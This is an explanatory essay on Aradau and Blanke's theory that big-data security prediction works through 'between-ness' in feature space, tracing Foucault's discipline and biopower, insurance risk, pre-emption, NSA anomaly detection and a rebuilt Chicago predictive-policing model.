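# Aradau and Blanke's "Politics of prediction": big data, security and the government of the future

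## How states governed uncertain futures before big data

In 2017 Claudia Aradau, a scholar of international politics, and Tobias Blanke, who works on computing and the humanities, published *Politics of prediction* in the *European Journal of Social Theory*. They argued that security agencies that predict from very large data sets govern people in a new way, because such predictions rest on relations between data points, which they named "between-ness". To compare this with earlier ways of governing, they drew mainly on the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault.

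### The timetable and the mortality table

Governmentality is Foucault's word for the forms of reasoning and the techniques by which some people govern the conduct of others. It covers much more than formal government and law. In *Security, Territory, Population*, a lecture course of 1977–78, Foucault illustrated the idea with theft. A state can forbid stealing and hang the thief. It can keep the same law but add inspections before the crime and prison with compulsory work after it. Or it can ask how many thefts a town of this kind usually has, what they cost, what it costs to catch and punish thieves, and whether it might be cheaper to tolerate slightly more theft. The law against stealing is the same in all three cases, but officials need different knowledge and use it differently.

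Discipline is power that trains and watches individuals in enclosed places. Early in *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault reproduces the rules that Léon Faucher drew up in the late 1830s for a house of young prisoners in Paris. The boys rise and dress in silence at the first drum-roll, make their beds at the second, and line up for chapel at the third, with five minutes between rolls. The day also includes nine hours of work and two of schooling. A supervisor knows what each boy ought to be doing at any minute and can see whether he is doing it. Past data here means the boy's own record, which shows what still needs correcting. The future is hardly uncertain, since the timetable already sets out what each boy will do.

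Biopower manages a population through rates, averages and probabilities. In his 1978 lectures, *Security, Territory, Population*, Foucault mostly calls these mechanisms "security", which is easily confused with the ordinary sense of police and armies. Smallpox is one example of how they worked, since eighteenth-century physicians and officials wanted to know how many people caught the disease, at what ages, how many died, and how likely an inoculated person was to die anyway. With these figures, they could compare deaths with and without inoculation and recommend a campaign, even though they did not know which child would fall ill. Later in the lectures, Foucault draws the notions of case, risk, danger and crisis from the same campaigns.

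The newer mechanisms also treat space differently from discipline. The French town of Richelieu, built from scratch in the 1630s, was a disciplinary space, laid out as a grid of rectangles with large plots for residents and small ones for trade. Eighteenth-century Nantes was an existing town that was growing. Its planners cut wide streets to let in air and goods, knowing that thieves would use them too, and they had to provide quays for an amount of shipping that nobody could know in advance. Foucault thought this was the characteristic problem of these mechanisms. Carts, boats, thieves and inhabitants keep arriving in an open series, and planners can only estimate their numbers from past counts, which works if conditions do not change much.

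Foucault told his audience not to read this as a history in stages. Prisons, his main example of discipline, try to correct inmates according to their risk of relapse, which is a probability. Programmes that work on probabilities in turn need files, diagnoses and surveillance of individuals. In his account, the dominant technique changes, and so does the way it uses the others. Showing that big data is recent is therefore not enough to add it to the list.

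### Risk as a frequency

Insurance is the clearest use of past rates. In its older technical sense, which comes from insurance, "risk" means how often a loss occurs across many similar cases, multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose 10,000 workers suffer 50 disabling accidents in a typical year, and each accident costs 20,000 francs to compensate. One worker's chance of an accident is 50/10,000, or 0.005, and the expected cost is 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 francs. A fund that collects a little over 100 francs from each worker will stay solvent even though no one knows which workers will be injured next.

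Ten years before the article with Blanke, Aradau and the political scientist Rens van Munster wrote about this logic in *Governing terrorism through risk* (2007), drawing on French histories of social insurance by François Ewald and Jacques Donzelot. Before insurance, an accident at work was a dispute about blame, and potentially about exploitation. With insurance, it came to be seen as something that work regularly produces. Injured workers received money and had no need to go to court or protest, and the factory stayed as it was. But insurance works only when there are many comparable cases and money can repair the loss.

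Unlike insurers, psychiatrists had to single out individuals, and Castel (1991), in *From dangerousness to risk*, described why this was difficult. Nineteenth-century doctors treated dangerousness as a quality of certain patients, yet the only proof was a violent act that might never happen. A doctor who confined a harmless patient would never learn of the mistake, while one who released a violent patient would be blamed. Doctors therefore confined people, but confining everyone under suspicion would have been too expensive, and the number in French institutions levelled off at around 100,000.

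Castel, a French sociologist, argued that administrators had since found a way to look for danger without starting from an individual patient. His example is GAMIN, a system that France began to install in 1976 to detect abnormalities in children. Every infant was examined at a few days, a few months and two years of age. The records combined medical facts, such as an illness of the mother or a difficult earlier pregnancy, with social ones, such as whether she was unmarried, a minor or a foreigner. When enough of these factors coincided, the system raised an automatic alert, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong with the child. A specialist, such as a social worker, then visited the family to find out whether there was any real danger.

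For Castel, this changed what surveillance works on. A prison supervisor has to be able to see the prisoner, whereas GAMIN's operators worked from files, and the people who met the families passed information to managers who decided what to do with it. Suspicion no longer required a symptom or an act, only a combination of attributes that specialists had listed beforehand as risk factors. Castel also wrote that "there is no longer a subject", only correlations between factors, which is too strong for his own example, since the alert sends a social worker to somebody's door. He conceded that a perfect system of prevention was a myth, but thought its logic was already at work.

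### Too few cases

The attacks of 11 September 2001 did not fit these approaches well. Insurers multiply the chance of a loss by its size, but nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an attack on that scale from a record containing only one, or put an upper limit on the damage from the next. Unlike mining accidents, attacks are also planned by people who adapt to changes in security. Adapting a phrase of Ewald's, Aradau and van Munster used "double infinity" to describe the combination of catastrophic consequences and radical uncertainty about when or whether they will occur.

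The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that modern societies produce dangers that cannot be calculated or insured against, and that governments can only pretend to control them. The insurance market offered evidence for this. An official of the US General Accounting Office testified that insurers and reinsurers had concluded that terrorism was "not an insurable risk at this time", and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which committed the government to share the losses. Aradau and van Munster saw the same episode as evidence that governing continued by other means when strict calculation failed, and they wanted to explain how. The act was a temporary measure to give private insurers time to build a market, and some insurers were already passing catastrophe risk on to investors, who would speculate on events that no actuary could price.

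Profiling ran into a similar difficulty. After the London bombings of July 2005, the Home Office reported that the four bombers were "unexceptional" and that nothing had marked them out. Aradau and van Munster argued that if no list of factors can identify an attacker, surveillance spreads to everyone. They added that it spread unevenly, because profiling by race and religion continued alongside checks on whole populations.

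### Precaution, pre-emption and preparedness

Although their requirements differ, all three are forms of anticipatory security governance, which means acting now, in the name of security, on events that have not happened.

Precaution came from environmental law, first in Germany in the 1970s. The usual formulation, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. For example, a regulator takes a precaution when it restricts a suspect chemical before the toxicology is complete. The regulator has identified the hazard but does not yet know how much harm it does.

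Pre-emption starts earlier, before the threat has taken definite form, and does not wait for evidence that it is probable. The standard case is the US National Security Strategy of September 2002. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) summarises it as a call for anticipatory attacks on potential enemies whose capacities and intentions were uncertain. Stockdale's *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security*, written for the international relations site E-IR, describes a smaller case. In March 2011 Canadian police arrested Mohamed Hersi, aged 25, as he boarded a flight from Toronto to Cairo. They alleged that he meant to go on to Somalia and train with the militant group Al-Shabaab, but admitted that their investigation had not shown him to be a direct threat to Canada. He was sentenced to ten years for attempting to participate in a terrorist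 activity. Stockdale grants that conspiracy law had long allowed arrests before a crime was carried out, so the case departs less from earlier practice than it seems to.

Preparedness means planning for the aftermath of an attack rather than trying to prevent it. A city can stock antidotes and rehearse the evacuation of its underground railway without estimating when an attack will come. Aradau and van Munster mention such contingency planning only in passing, as what follows once planners accept that the catastrophe will happen.

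The literature does not clearly distinguish between these terms. Aradau and van Munster discuss both the invasion of Iraq and Britain's detention of terrorist suspects without trial as precaution. They list four ideas behind these policies: no level of risk is acceptable, planning starts from the worst case, the damage would be irreversible, and the burden of proof falls on the suspect. They note that in London's Belmarsh prison, it hardly mattered whether the evidence against a detainee was a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels or something more serious. The detainee had to show that he was harmless, which is nearly impossible when the accusation is about the future.

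This describes the detention policy well, but the precautionary principle less well. The Rio text refers to cost-effective measures, which leaves room to weigh one harm against another, while "zero risk" does not. Stern and Wiener make a related policy objection, that acting only on worst cases creates dangers of its own. They want officials to count the risks a measure adds as well as those it removes. Governments already had a procedure for reviewing precautionary rules on health and the environment, but had none for counterterrorism.

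Tony Blair defended the Iraq war in March 2004 by asking his audience to imagine themselves in his position, with the intelligence in front of them: "would you prefer us to act, even if it turns out to be wrong?" Castel's psychiatrists reasoned the same way, because they risked their careers if they failed to intervene but risked nothing by intervening needlessly. Unlike the psychiatrists' mistakes, which stayed hidden, Blair's came to light when inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq.

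### From probability to possibility

When past frequencies do not provide grounds for action, states need another basis for acting. Aradau and van Munster first argued, in 2007, that a minister or an administrator simply decides when expert knowledge reaches its limit. *Taming the future* (Aradau and van Munster, 2008), a chapter published the following year, described a future of "expected and undeniable catastrophe", certain to come but at an unknown time. By 2011 they were giving more weight to imagination. A scenario of the next attack makes an unknown event definite enough to act on, and the people who write the scenario often act on it themselves.

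Louise Amoore, a geographer at Durham University, gave the best-known version of the argument in the 2013 book *The Politics of Possibility*. Under a logic of probability, officials can set aside a very unlikely event. Amoore argued that security agencies had stopped doing this and were acting on what might happen, however improbable. To do so, they combined data such as a route, a payment and a travelling companion into a picture of what a person could turn out to be.

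*Life Beyond Big Data*, by Amoore and Piotukh, examines the data techniques themselves. Nineteenth-century statisticians counted or sampled a population and looked for rates. Analysts now "ingest" text, images, audio and tables together, treat the sample as if it were everything, and let software find the strongest patterns. In one example, a drug company wanted to know why epilepsy patients were switching to a rival's product. Its software broke patients' online posts into single words and mapped the links between brand names, side effects, moods and life events. The company was looking for signs that come before a switch, which its surveys of patients and doctors had not revealed.

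In *The Future Perfect of Suspicion and Prediction as a Dispositive of Security* (2024), Didier Bigo, a political sociologist who has studied police and border agencies for decades, doubts that "uncertainty" describes the state of mind behind such practices. He finds that security professionals treat the future as something they already know and use weak correlations in place of facts about a suspect. Court testimony from 2015 on the American no-fly list gives some support to both views. Justice Department officials called the listings "predictive judgments" and also spoke of "an uncertain context", while a former CIA analyst testified to having seen no sign that the government had assessed whether the predictions were valid.

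Agencies still used probability after they turned to possibility. Amoore and Piotukh explain that analytic software joins records either by an exact match, such as a shared telephone number, or "probabilistically", through correlations between data points from different sources. But agencies no longer required, as insurers did, that a probability of attack be based on a count of past attacks.

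## The 2017 argument that prediction works through distances between data points

Agencies that could not predict attacks by counting past ones needed another basis for prediction. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting phone and internet records in bulk. Officials replied that they needed all of the data to find the few people who mattered. Aradau examined that reply in two 2015 articles, one of them written with Blanke, that led up to the 2017 argument.

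### Needles and hay

Aradau begins *The signature of security* with evidence that Iain Lobban, then head of GCHQ, gave to a parliamentary committee in November 2013. Lobban denied that his staff were "crystal ball gazers" and said they did detective work. He compared the internet to an enormous hay field, where his staff collected hay from the parts they could reach that might contain needles or fragments of needles. Aradau thinks the crystal ball is the better comparison.

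Detectives find clues by noticing what does not fit, so they need a firm idea of what is normal. Sherlock Holmes can interpret a footprint because he takes a stable social order for granted and knows what to expect from the people in it. Security agencies say that terrorism offers no such background, since terrorists change their methods and the next attack will not look like the last. They therefore want to collect all the data first, so that they can work out from it both what is normal and what is not.

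Aradau argues that data mining relies on resemblance. In *The Order of Things*, Foucault described how European scholars up to the sixteenth century treated likeness as a source of knowledge. They held that things lying side by side were alike, and that one thing could imitate another from far away. Aradau finds both ideas in data mining. Clustering software measures the distances between data points, groups the closest ones and then widens the radius. Analysts suspect people who are in contact with a known suspect, or who encrypt their messages as terrorists do. Once likeness is enough to raise suspicion, almost anything can count as a sign, including a one-way plane ticket.

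Aradau seriously compares this reasoning to astrology. The German philosopher Theodor Adorno studied the astrology column of the *Los Angeles Times* and concluded that astrology was irrational because it connected two bodies of knowledge without evidence, though neither was irrational in itself. Aradau sees a similar gap between a competent calculation and the conclusion that some pattern of data marks a terrorist. Outsiders cannot check that step. When Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported on GCHQ's methods, it blacked out even the number of "selection rules" that the system applied.

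Romania's communist secret police, the Securitate, also built suspicion out of banal details, but they recorded their doubts. The anthropologist Katherine Verdery found that her own file ran to nearly 3,000 pages. One officer had concluded that she was not an American spy, while others concluded that she was. Someone had repeatedly written "Is this true?" in the margins of typed reports. Aradau argues that big data has no equivalent of these doubts, because engineers design algorithms to tolerate errors and expect larger datasets to correct themselves.

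The comparison to astrology goes too far. Engineers measure errors, and anyone who knows how past cases turned out can test a cluster against them, which astrologers don't do. The comparison works best for terrorism, where there are hardly any past cases to test against.

### What more data can and cannot do

Much of Aradau and Blanke's (2015) *The (Big) Data-security assemblage* is about errors. They assume that the secret methods of the NSA and GCHQ are unlikely to be far ahead of published computer science, and they use the published work to judge what officials said. In one example, taken from a data mining textbook, an agency tracks a billion people for 1,000 days and suspects any two who stay in the same hotel at the same time more than once. Any given pair is extremely unlikely to do this by chance. But a billion people form about 500 quadrillion pairs, so about 250,000 pairs, or one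 in two trillion, would look suspicious even if nobody were plotting anything. Tracking more people makes this worse, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the population.

The computer scientist Edward Felten made a related point about phone records. An analyst can start from a suspect's number, follow its calls to other numbers, and then follow the calls from those. Each step is a "hop". Felten showed that fewer hops gave better results. He also thought programs that search phone records this way were better at confirming an analyst's suspicions than at finding new suspects.

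A federal judge had taken the opposite view in 2013, when he dismissed the American Civil Liberties Union's challenge to the NSA's phone records programme. He described the programme as a "wide net" that could catch "gossamer contacts" between suspected terrorists. An appeals court overturned his decision in May 2015 and found the programme unlawful, drawing partly on a declaration by Felten. But the court did not question the government's claims about the powers of algorithms.

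Web companies had encouraged people to trust in the sheer volume of data. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, said that Google did not necessarily have better algorithms than everybody else, only more data. Relying on volume works for language, where the important words recur often. Terrorist attacks are more like rare words, which statistical methods tend to neglect. To find rare events, an analyst has to split the data into groups and decide what counts as suspicious, such as calling a particular number in Maryland. Aradau and Blanke stress that an analyst generally cannot make these decisions from the data alone.

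The same point also weakens the official defence that nobody's privacy suffers as long as a computer examines the records and people see only a tiny fraction of them. People are involved from the start, because they choose what the computer looks for, tune it and evaluate the results.

Aradau and Blanke concluded that the theories and methods of big data were less new than the agencies or many of their critics believed. Two years later they argued that governing people through prediction with big data nevertheless differs from discipline and biopower. The two positions are compatible, because an old method can change how officials govern once they apply it often enough and to enough records.

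### From features to between-ness

This summary of the 2017 argument is based on the abstract of *Politics of prediction*. The details of how the argument works come from two later restatements, a 2018 chapter by Blanke and a 2022 book by Aradau and Blanke.

In the abstract, Aradau and Blanke first say that security professionals have adopted the language and methods of computing, from "connecting the dots" to data mining for counterinsurgency, because these seem to promise insight into unknown futures. They then place prediction within three "governmental apparatuses" (discipline, biopower and big data) and claim that big data produces a "time/space" of its own.

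In Foucault's example of Faucher's house for young prisoners, space was a closed building and time was a sequence of drum-rolls. For the officials he describes comparing smallpox deaths, space was a whole territory and time was a run of past years from which they could project a rate. Aradau and Blanke argue that prediction with big data rests on a time/space of "between-ness". They illustrate it with predictive policing, in which police use data and algorithms to estimate where crime will occur, or who will be involved, so that they can act before it happens.

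Blanke (2018) explains the geometry in *The geometric rationality of innocence in algorithmic decisions*. Algorithms work with features, which are recorded attributes such as a person's gender, height, weight and age. Each feature becomes an axis, so these four make a four-dimensional feature space in which each person is a single point. In principle, a programmer can use hundreds of thousands of features. A point is defined by how much space lies between it and the others, which Blanke calls "in-betweenness". Aradau and Blanke (2022), in *Algorithmic Reason*, use the term "betweenness" and define it more technically, as the measure of the shortest path between two data points.

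In ordinary geometry that path is a straight line. With two features, x and y, its length is

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

and every further feature adds another squared difference under the root. Programmers can also choose other measures of distance, which may change which points are neighbours.

The algorithm then partitions the space into zones and gives every point in a zone the same label, such as high or low risk. A decision tree does this with a series of yes-or-no questions, which in Blanke's example group together everyone who is female, taller than 1.70 metres and heavier than 65 kilograms. Nearest-neighbour methods group points that lie close together. Neural networks can draw winding boundaries, which are often more accurate but hard for people to interpret. Amoore and Piotukh had already treated partitioning as one of the basic processes of analytics, so Aradau and Blanke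 mainly add the emphasis on distance.

The zones also cover empty parts of the space. Blanke notes that algorithms create labels for examples that "might be found in the future" as well as for those already in the data. This is probably the clearest way in which between-ness involves time, because the position a person will occupy already has a label before that person appears in any record.

### Why more features demand more data

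Blanke uses the same geometry to explain why organisations want so much data. Suppose an analyst divides each feature's axis into ten equal parts and wants at least one example for every combination. One feature needs 10 examples, and two need 100. Blanke's four would need 10,000, and ten would need ten billion. With fewer examples, many points have no close neighbours, and the analyst can learn little about them from the distances. Each added feature therefore requires more examples, and Blanke thinks the drive for big data comes from the attempt to fill the space.

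The demand for more data seems to contradict the 2015 warning that more data produces more false suspects. Blanke's evidence is a well-known 2001 paper in which Michele Banko and Eric Brill showed that software became more accurate as they gave it more data. But their task, resolving ambiguities in language, was a favourable case because more text brings more examples of almost everything, whereas more hotel records bring many more innocent guests and very few terrorists. Analysts can also drop features, which is often easier than collecting more examples, so the demand for data is less inevitable than Blanke makes it sound.

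False suspects remain a problem even when reported accuracy is high. In 2018 the media reported that ASI Data Science, which had £600,000 of British government funding, had built a tool that detected 94% of Islamic State propaganda with 99.99% accuracy. The government said that only 50 out of a million randomly selected videos would need additional human review. Blanke objects that nobody outside the company knew how it had measured accuracy, and that at Facebook's scale the same rate would still mean reviewing 50,000 items a day.

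### An illustration with three places

In this invented example, a police department scores places from 0 to 1 on two features, the number of recent burglaries nearby and the number of empty buildings. It has labelled place H, at (0.8, 0.6), as high risk and place L, at (0.3, 0.4), as low risk. A new place, C, is at (0.5, 0.7) and gets the label of whichever of the two is nearer. An analyst then decides that empty buildings should count for less and halves the empty-buildings score for all three places.

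| | Distance from C to H | Distance from C to L | Label for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.32 | √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36 | High risk |
| Second feature halved | √(0.3² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.30 | √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25 | Low risk |

Nothing has happened in any of the three places. A smaller change would have been enough, since the label switches once the analyst multiplies the second feature by less than about 0.79.

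A new record can also change C's label. Suppose the department adds another low-risk place at (0.5, 0.5) on the original scale. This place is only 0.20 from C, so C becomes low risk because of what officers recorded somewhere else. "Between-ness" is a good name for this dependence on other points and on the scale somebody chose to measure them.

Decision trees, however, never calculate the distance between two points. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. If it splits H from L halfway along the second feature, the threshold is 0.5, and C, at 0.7, is high risk. After the halving, the threshold is 0.25 and C is at 0.35, so C is still high risk. If the tree uses the first feature instead, the threshold is 0.55 and C is low risk both before and after the halving. C's classification here depends on which feature the tree uses, but not on the scale.

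The same is true of random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees and which Aradau and Blanke list among the common methods of predictive policing. So their definition of betweenness as a shortest path fits nearest-neighbour and clustering methods, but not all of the systems they have in mind. "Partition" describes all of these methods better. A looser sense of betweenness still applies to trees, because a tree's thresholds depend on the records of other people or places.

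### Hotspots and near-real-time decisions

According to the abstract of *Politics of prediction*, predictive policing "actualizes" between-ness in two ways, as hotspots and as near-real-time decisions. A hotspot is a small area that police mark for attention because of recorded or predicted crime. Police used hotspots well before they had big data, when analysts counted past crimes on a map and marked the places with the most. The data scientist Colleen McCue, whom Aradau and Blanke quote in their 2022 book, wanted police to move from counting and "chasing" crime to anticipating it.

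Latitude and longitude are only two of the many axes in a feature space, so software can mark a street where the police have never recorded a crime if it is close enough to high-crime places in that space. The hotspot that officers see is a zone of the feature space that the software has translated back into a map. Aradau and Blanke consider this one of the main differences from older hotspot policing, which reproduces past areas of crime.

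The difference is smaller in practice than in principle. When Aradau and Blanke later built such models from Chicago police data, latitude and longitude were among the strongest predictors. This suggests that much of the prediction still consisted of forecasting crime where the police had recorded it before.

The near-real-time decisions come from repeating the calculation. CivicScape, a company that sold predictive software to police, repartitioned the space every day or even every hour, whereas officials could use a mortality table for years. New records kept changing the relations between the points, so a street could become a hotspot and stop being one without any crime there. Aradau and Blanke add that the result changes the officers' routine for the day more than it gives them a vision of the future.

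### Comparison with risk rates, discipline and pre-emption

These methods still use the insurers' idea of risk as a frequency. If 8 of the 100 points nearest to a person belong to people whom courts later convicted, software can report a risk of 8%, the same kind of rate an insurer uses. Aradau and Blanke themselves insisted in 2015 that algorithms still rely on probability.

The group in which the software counts has changed. An insurer puts all the workers in one fund, fixes the group in advance and assigns everyone in it the same rate. A nearest-neighbour method forms a separate group around each person, whose members depend on the features, the scale and the data. Aradau and Blanke describe a similar contrast in their 2022 book. Statisticians remove the details of individual cases to get stable totals and averages, while algorithms need as many of those details as possible.

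GAMIN, the French system for screening infants, is somewhere in between, since specialists chose its risk factors in advance. People who build a feature space also choose the attributes, but they do not need to know which combinations are dangerous, because the algorithm derives those from labelled examples.

The contrast with discipline is more open to dispute. Many scholars of surveillance hold that governance by risk has replaced governance by discipline and no longer addresses the individual. De Laat (2019) rejects this view in *The disciplinary power of predictive algorithms*. Aradau and Blanke can say that big data differs from discipline without saying that it has replaced discipline. But people who learn which features count against them may change their behaviour to get a better label, which would be a fairly traditional form of discipline.

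Aradau and Blanke do not mention pre-emption in the 2017 abstract. Blanke makes the connection a year later, writing that algorithms create innocent and non-innocent subjects for others to act on "pre-emptively". In both pre-emption and algorithmic prediction, officials act before an offence and without evidence of one. Yet pre-emption after 2001 relied on imagined worst cases, while a partition requires many past cases and does not require anyone to imagine a particular event. Pre-emption was also so exceptional that Blair had to defend it in public, whereas an algorithm routinely labels every point, including the great majority on which nobody will ever act.

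Predicting from distances between data points suits burglary better than terrorism. Police record many burglaries, each with a time and a fixed address, so there are plenty of data points to compare. The objections that Aradau and Blanke raised in 2015 about rare events are therefore weaker for burglary.

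## How the authors extended the idea, 2018 to 2022

Software has plenty of past burglaries to compare, but intelligence agencies often look for people who resemble nobody they have caught before. Aradau and Blanke (2017) took up this harder case in *Governing others*, which went online in November 2017 and came out in the *European Journal of International Security* in 2018. It argues that agencies with very large data sets pick out dangerous people as anomalies, meaning data points that look suspicious because they lie far from the others. Aradau and Blanke reworked the argument for chapter 3 of their 2022 book, *Algorithmic Reason*.

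### Why an anomaly is neither an enemy nor an abnormal person

An enemy belongs to another side, and in a conventional war enemy soldiers wear uniforms. An abnormal person falls outside a norm, which may be a social rule or a statistical average. Both labels depend on a standard set before anyone looks at the data, either a line between friend and foe or a definition of normal conduct.

Finding an anomaly requires only a set of records and a way to compare them. Aradau and Blanke draw on Georges Canguilhem, a French historian of medicine, to distinguish anomalies from violations of a norm. He noted that "anomaly" comes from a Greek word for uneven ground, not from the Greek word for law or the Latin word for norm. A person whose heart is on the right side of the chest has an anomaly but may be healthy. Similarly, a phone that its owner uses once a month differs from most phones, but using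 it that way breaks no rule.

Statisticians often remove outliers because they distort averages, but security agencies look for them. A report by the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research, leaked by Snowden, says outliers such as rarely used telephone numbers are often "exactly what SIGINT is interested in" (SIGINT is signals intelligence). An NSA document on XKeyScore, a program for searching internet data, advises analysts to find terrorists who have no link to a known suspect by looking for anomalous events, such as somebody whose language is out of place in the region or somebody "searching the web for suspicious stuff".

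The language example fits the theory well, since a Portuguese speaker in Lahore is unusual but has done nothing wrong. But the web search example fits badly, because an analyst needs a list of suspicious subjects to apply it, and such a list is a norm. Similarity and dissimilarity therefore replace the older pairs of friend/enemy and normal/abnormal less completely than *Governing others* claims. In the book, the authors concede in passing that anomalies carry normative assumptions too.

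Anomalies are also very difficult to find in large datasets. After the 2009 attack at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA asked for projects that could detect anomalies in data about the people there. It estimated that one year's records on about 65,000 people would form a network of roughly 15 million nodes and 4.7 billion links. DARPA admitted that no established technique could search so much data without an unacceptable number of false alarms.

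### Conference calls and the position of the innocent

Blanke describes a smaller search that worked, an example from Colleen McCue, the data scientist who wanted police to anticipate crime rather than respond to it. Her team had records of conference calls that included each conference's ID number, the participants' telephone numbers, the duration and the date. The software sorted the calls into three clusters by day of the month and number of participants. One cluster, which lay apart in a corner of the plot, belonged to a professional criminal network.

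The criminals' calls resembled each other and differed from everyone else's, so the method used both likeness and difference. The clusters did not depend on what the participants said and needed little detail about them. McCue counts this as an advantage because it lets surveillance proceed with little attention to privacy limits. The clusters of ordinary calls also gave her a model of normality that could change as new calls came in.

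This is a single success, however, and Blanke does not say how many outlying clusters investigators looked into and found harmless. A charity whose trustees happened to hold calls of the same size on the same days would have appeared in the same corner.

Blanke draws a general account of innocence from such cases. A criminal court presumes the accused innocent until the prosecution proves an act, whereas in a feature space a point counts as innocent only if it lies neither too close to the innocent points nor too far from them. In 2022, Aradau and Blanke give two reasons why agencies might suspect a point that is too close. People who phone one another constantly and hardly anyone else form a tight clique, which the Heilbronn report treats as worth finding. Some experts in anomaly detection also assume that people with something to hide will imitate ordinary behaviour, so they look for records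 that are almost normal.

It is hard for people to defend themselves against either suspicion without knowing where the other data points are. But the comparison with the presumption of innocence is loose, because an outlier is usually only a lead for investigators, and a court would still require proof of an act. Blanke's argument is strongest where people can face consequences based on the data without a court first reviewing the case.

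### The journalist whom the NSA took for a courier

The NSA picked out Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, with SKYNET, a program that analysed records from mobile phone networks in Pakistan. NSA analysts looked at who travelled together, who stayed overnight with friends and who swapped handsets or SIM cards unusually often. The leaked slides label Zaidan a member of both Al Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also an employee of Al Jazeera. Aradau and Blanke argue that anomaly detection lets analysts leave such contradictions unresolved, because a pattern of phone use is unusual regardless of who the person is.

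But SKYNET seems to have relied on resemblance at least as much as on anomaly. The slides are titled "Courier Detection via Machine Learning" and describe a search for "different people using phones in similar ways". The analysts also built patterns from the records of earlier targets. A reporter who meets militants probably travels and calls much as their courier does, so Zaidan may have been flagged because his records resembled a courier's. Aradau had described this reasoning from likeness in 2015.

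In March 2017 Zaidan sued the US government with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly escaped five drone strikes in Syria. Both alleged that they were on the American "Kill List". Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims because he had not adequately alleged a link between SKYNET and the list. She found Kareem's claim plausible but dismissed it in September 2019, after the government invoked state secrets. An appeals court later held that Kareem's claim was not plausible either, because many armed forces were active where the strikes took place.

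Aradau and Blanke conclude that people whom an agency marks as anomalies can hardly contest the label, and that leaving race out of the features does not remove racism from the results. They borrow the philosopher Achille Mbembe's term "nanoracism", which he uses for prejudice in small everyday gestures, and apply it to the way agencies treat trivial details of travel and phone calls as grounds for suspicion. The court rulings are weaker evidence for what is special about anomalies, because they depended on secrecy and missing proof, and a man whom an informer had wrongly named would have faced the same obstacles.

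### Rebuilding a police model from Chicago's records

Chapter 2 of *Algorithmic Reason* returns to predictive policing. Most companies that sell such software keep the code secret, but CivicScape, founded by a former Chicago police commander, published its code on GitHub in 2017. Quartz's *A predictive policing startup released all its code* quoted the company's belief that "many eyes make our tools better for all".

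CivicScape did not publish the crime data needed to train the model, though. When Aradau and Blanke asked for it, the company pointed them to the open records of American police departments, and they chose Chicago's file of reported crimes since 2001. The published code was not enough to reproduce the whole system, so they built their own version in R and Python. They left out some of CivicScape's other inputs, such as the weather.

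Each crime in the Chicago data has 22 features, including the type of offence. Several features record location, including the block, ward, police beat, latitude and longitude. Theft is the most common offence, and homicide is not among the top ten.

They began by clustering past crimes. A few lines of code grouped crimes that were close together, counted the crimes in each group and coloured a map by the totals. The map showed three hotspots, but a second view of the clusters showed crimes spread across the whole city. The authors warn that heatmaps often mislead in this way.

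Next they trained a decision tree on a wider set of features and used it to predict crime at every possible location in Chicago, including places with no crime in the file. The tree was less than 80% accurate. It found two of the three hotspots but missed the one in the inner city, where the locations were too close together. It also marked potential new hotspots in the bottom right corner of the map.

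Finally, Aradau and Blanke looked at decision boundaries, the lines that separate high-crime from low-crime zones in the feature space. The book's pictures of these boundaries use simulated data, because the real crimes overlap too much to print legibly. For the decision tree, they generated 150 random points in three regions. The tree divided this space into what look like unconnected patches, whereas a neural network produced connected zones with a more complicated border. The pictures show how the two methods behave but give no information about crime in Chicago.

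Aradau and Blanke produced over 100 different partitions. The most accurate reached "well over 85%", and neural networks and random forests gave the best results. CivicScape combined 100 neural networks to predict violent crime in Chicago. Aradau and Blanke care more about the variety of partitions than about their accuracy. They could not fully justify where any of the dividing lines fell, and police using a different partition would presumably have patrolled somewhat different streets.

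### What the accuracy figures leave out

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. It means little without the base rate, which here is the share of places and times where a crime occurs. Suppose that a police department divides a day into 10,000 combinations of area and hour, and that crimes occur in 100 of them. These are invented figures, with two imaginary programs:

| | Crimes predicted, out of 100 | False alarms | Accuracy |
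|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "no crime" | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Right about 85% of crimes and 85% of quiet hours | 85 | 1,485 | 85% |

The useless program is more accurate. Only about one in 18 of the other program's alerts is correct, although a department might still find that program helpful.

The chapter gives no base rate for Chicago. A file of reported crimes also contains no examples of places without crime, so whoever trains the model has to construct them, and the number they add affects how meaningful the 85% figure is. The authors do not explain how they constructed these examples.

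CivicScape was more careful in its documentation. It reported errors separately for crimes and for periods without crime, hour by hour, for areas with a radius of about three blocks. It also compared its results with a model like the ones many departments already used. Because crime is rare, the company dropped many of the periods without crime before training. In *Can Open-Source Fix Predictive Policing?*, a close reading of the same code, Ciston, Mann and colleagues (2025) report that crimes made up 50% of the training data as a result. A model trained on such data overstates the chance of crime unless someone corrects its predictions afterwards.

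Aradau and Blanke do not report a test on later data either. Such a test would train the model on records up to a certain date and compare its predictions with the crimes that followed. Without it, the new hotspots could be discoveries or accidents of the method. When a tree splits on latitude and longitude, it divides the map into rectangles, and a rectangle around known crimes also includes any quiet streets between them. The experiment supports the claim that software can label places with no recorded crime as hotspots, but it doesn't show whether those labels are right. Blanke had warned in 2018 that high accuracy figures should never be enough to reassure anyone, and that warning also applies to his own figure of 85%.

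Even a test on later data would be limited, because it would compare predictions with the crimes police later recorded. Aradau and Blanke note that police records don't include all crime. Their Chicago list leaves out white-collar crime, which reaches the authorities by other routes, and they remark that a map of white-collar crime would scare tourists away from Manhattan. They also argue that crime locations reflect a history of inequality and racism, because police have watched some areas much more closely than others.

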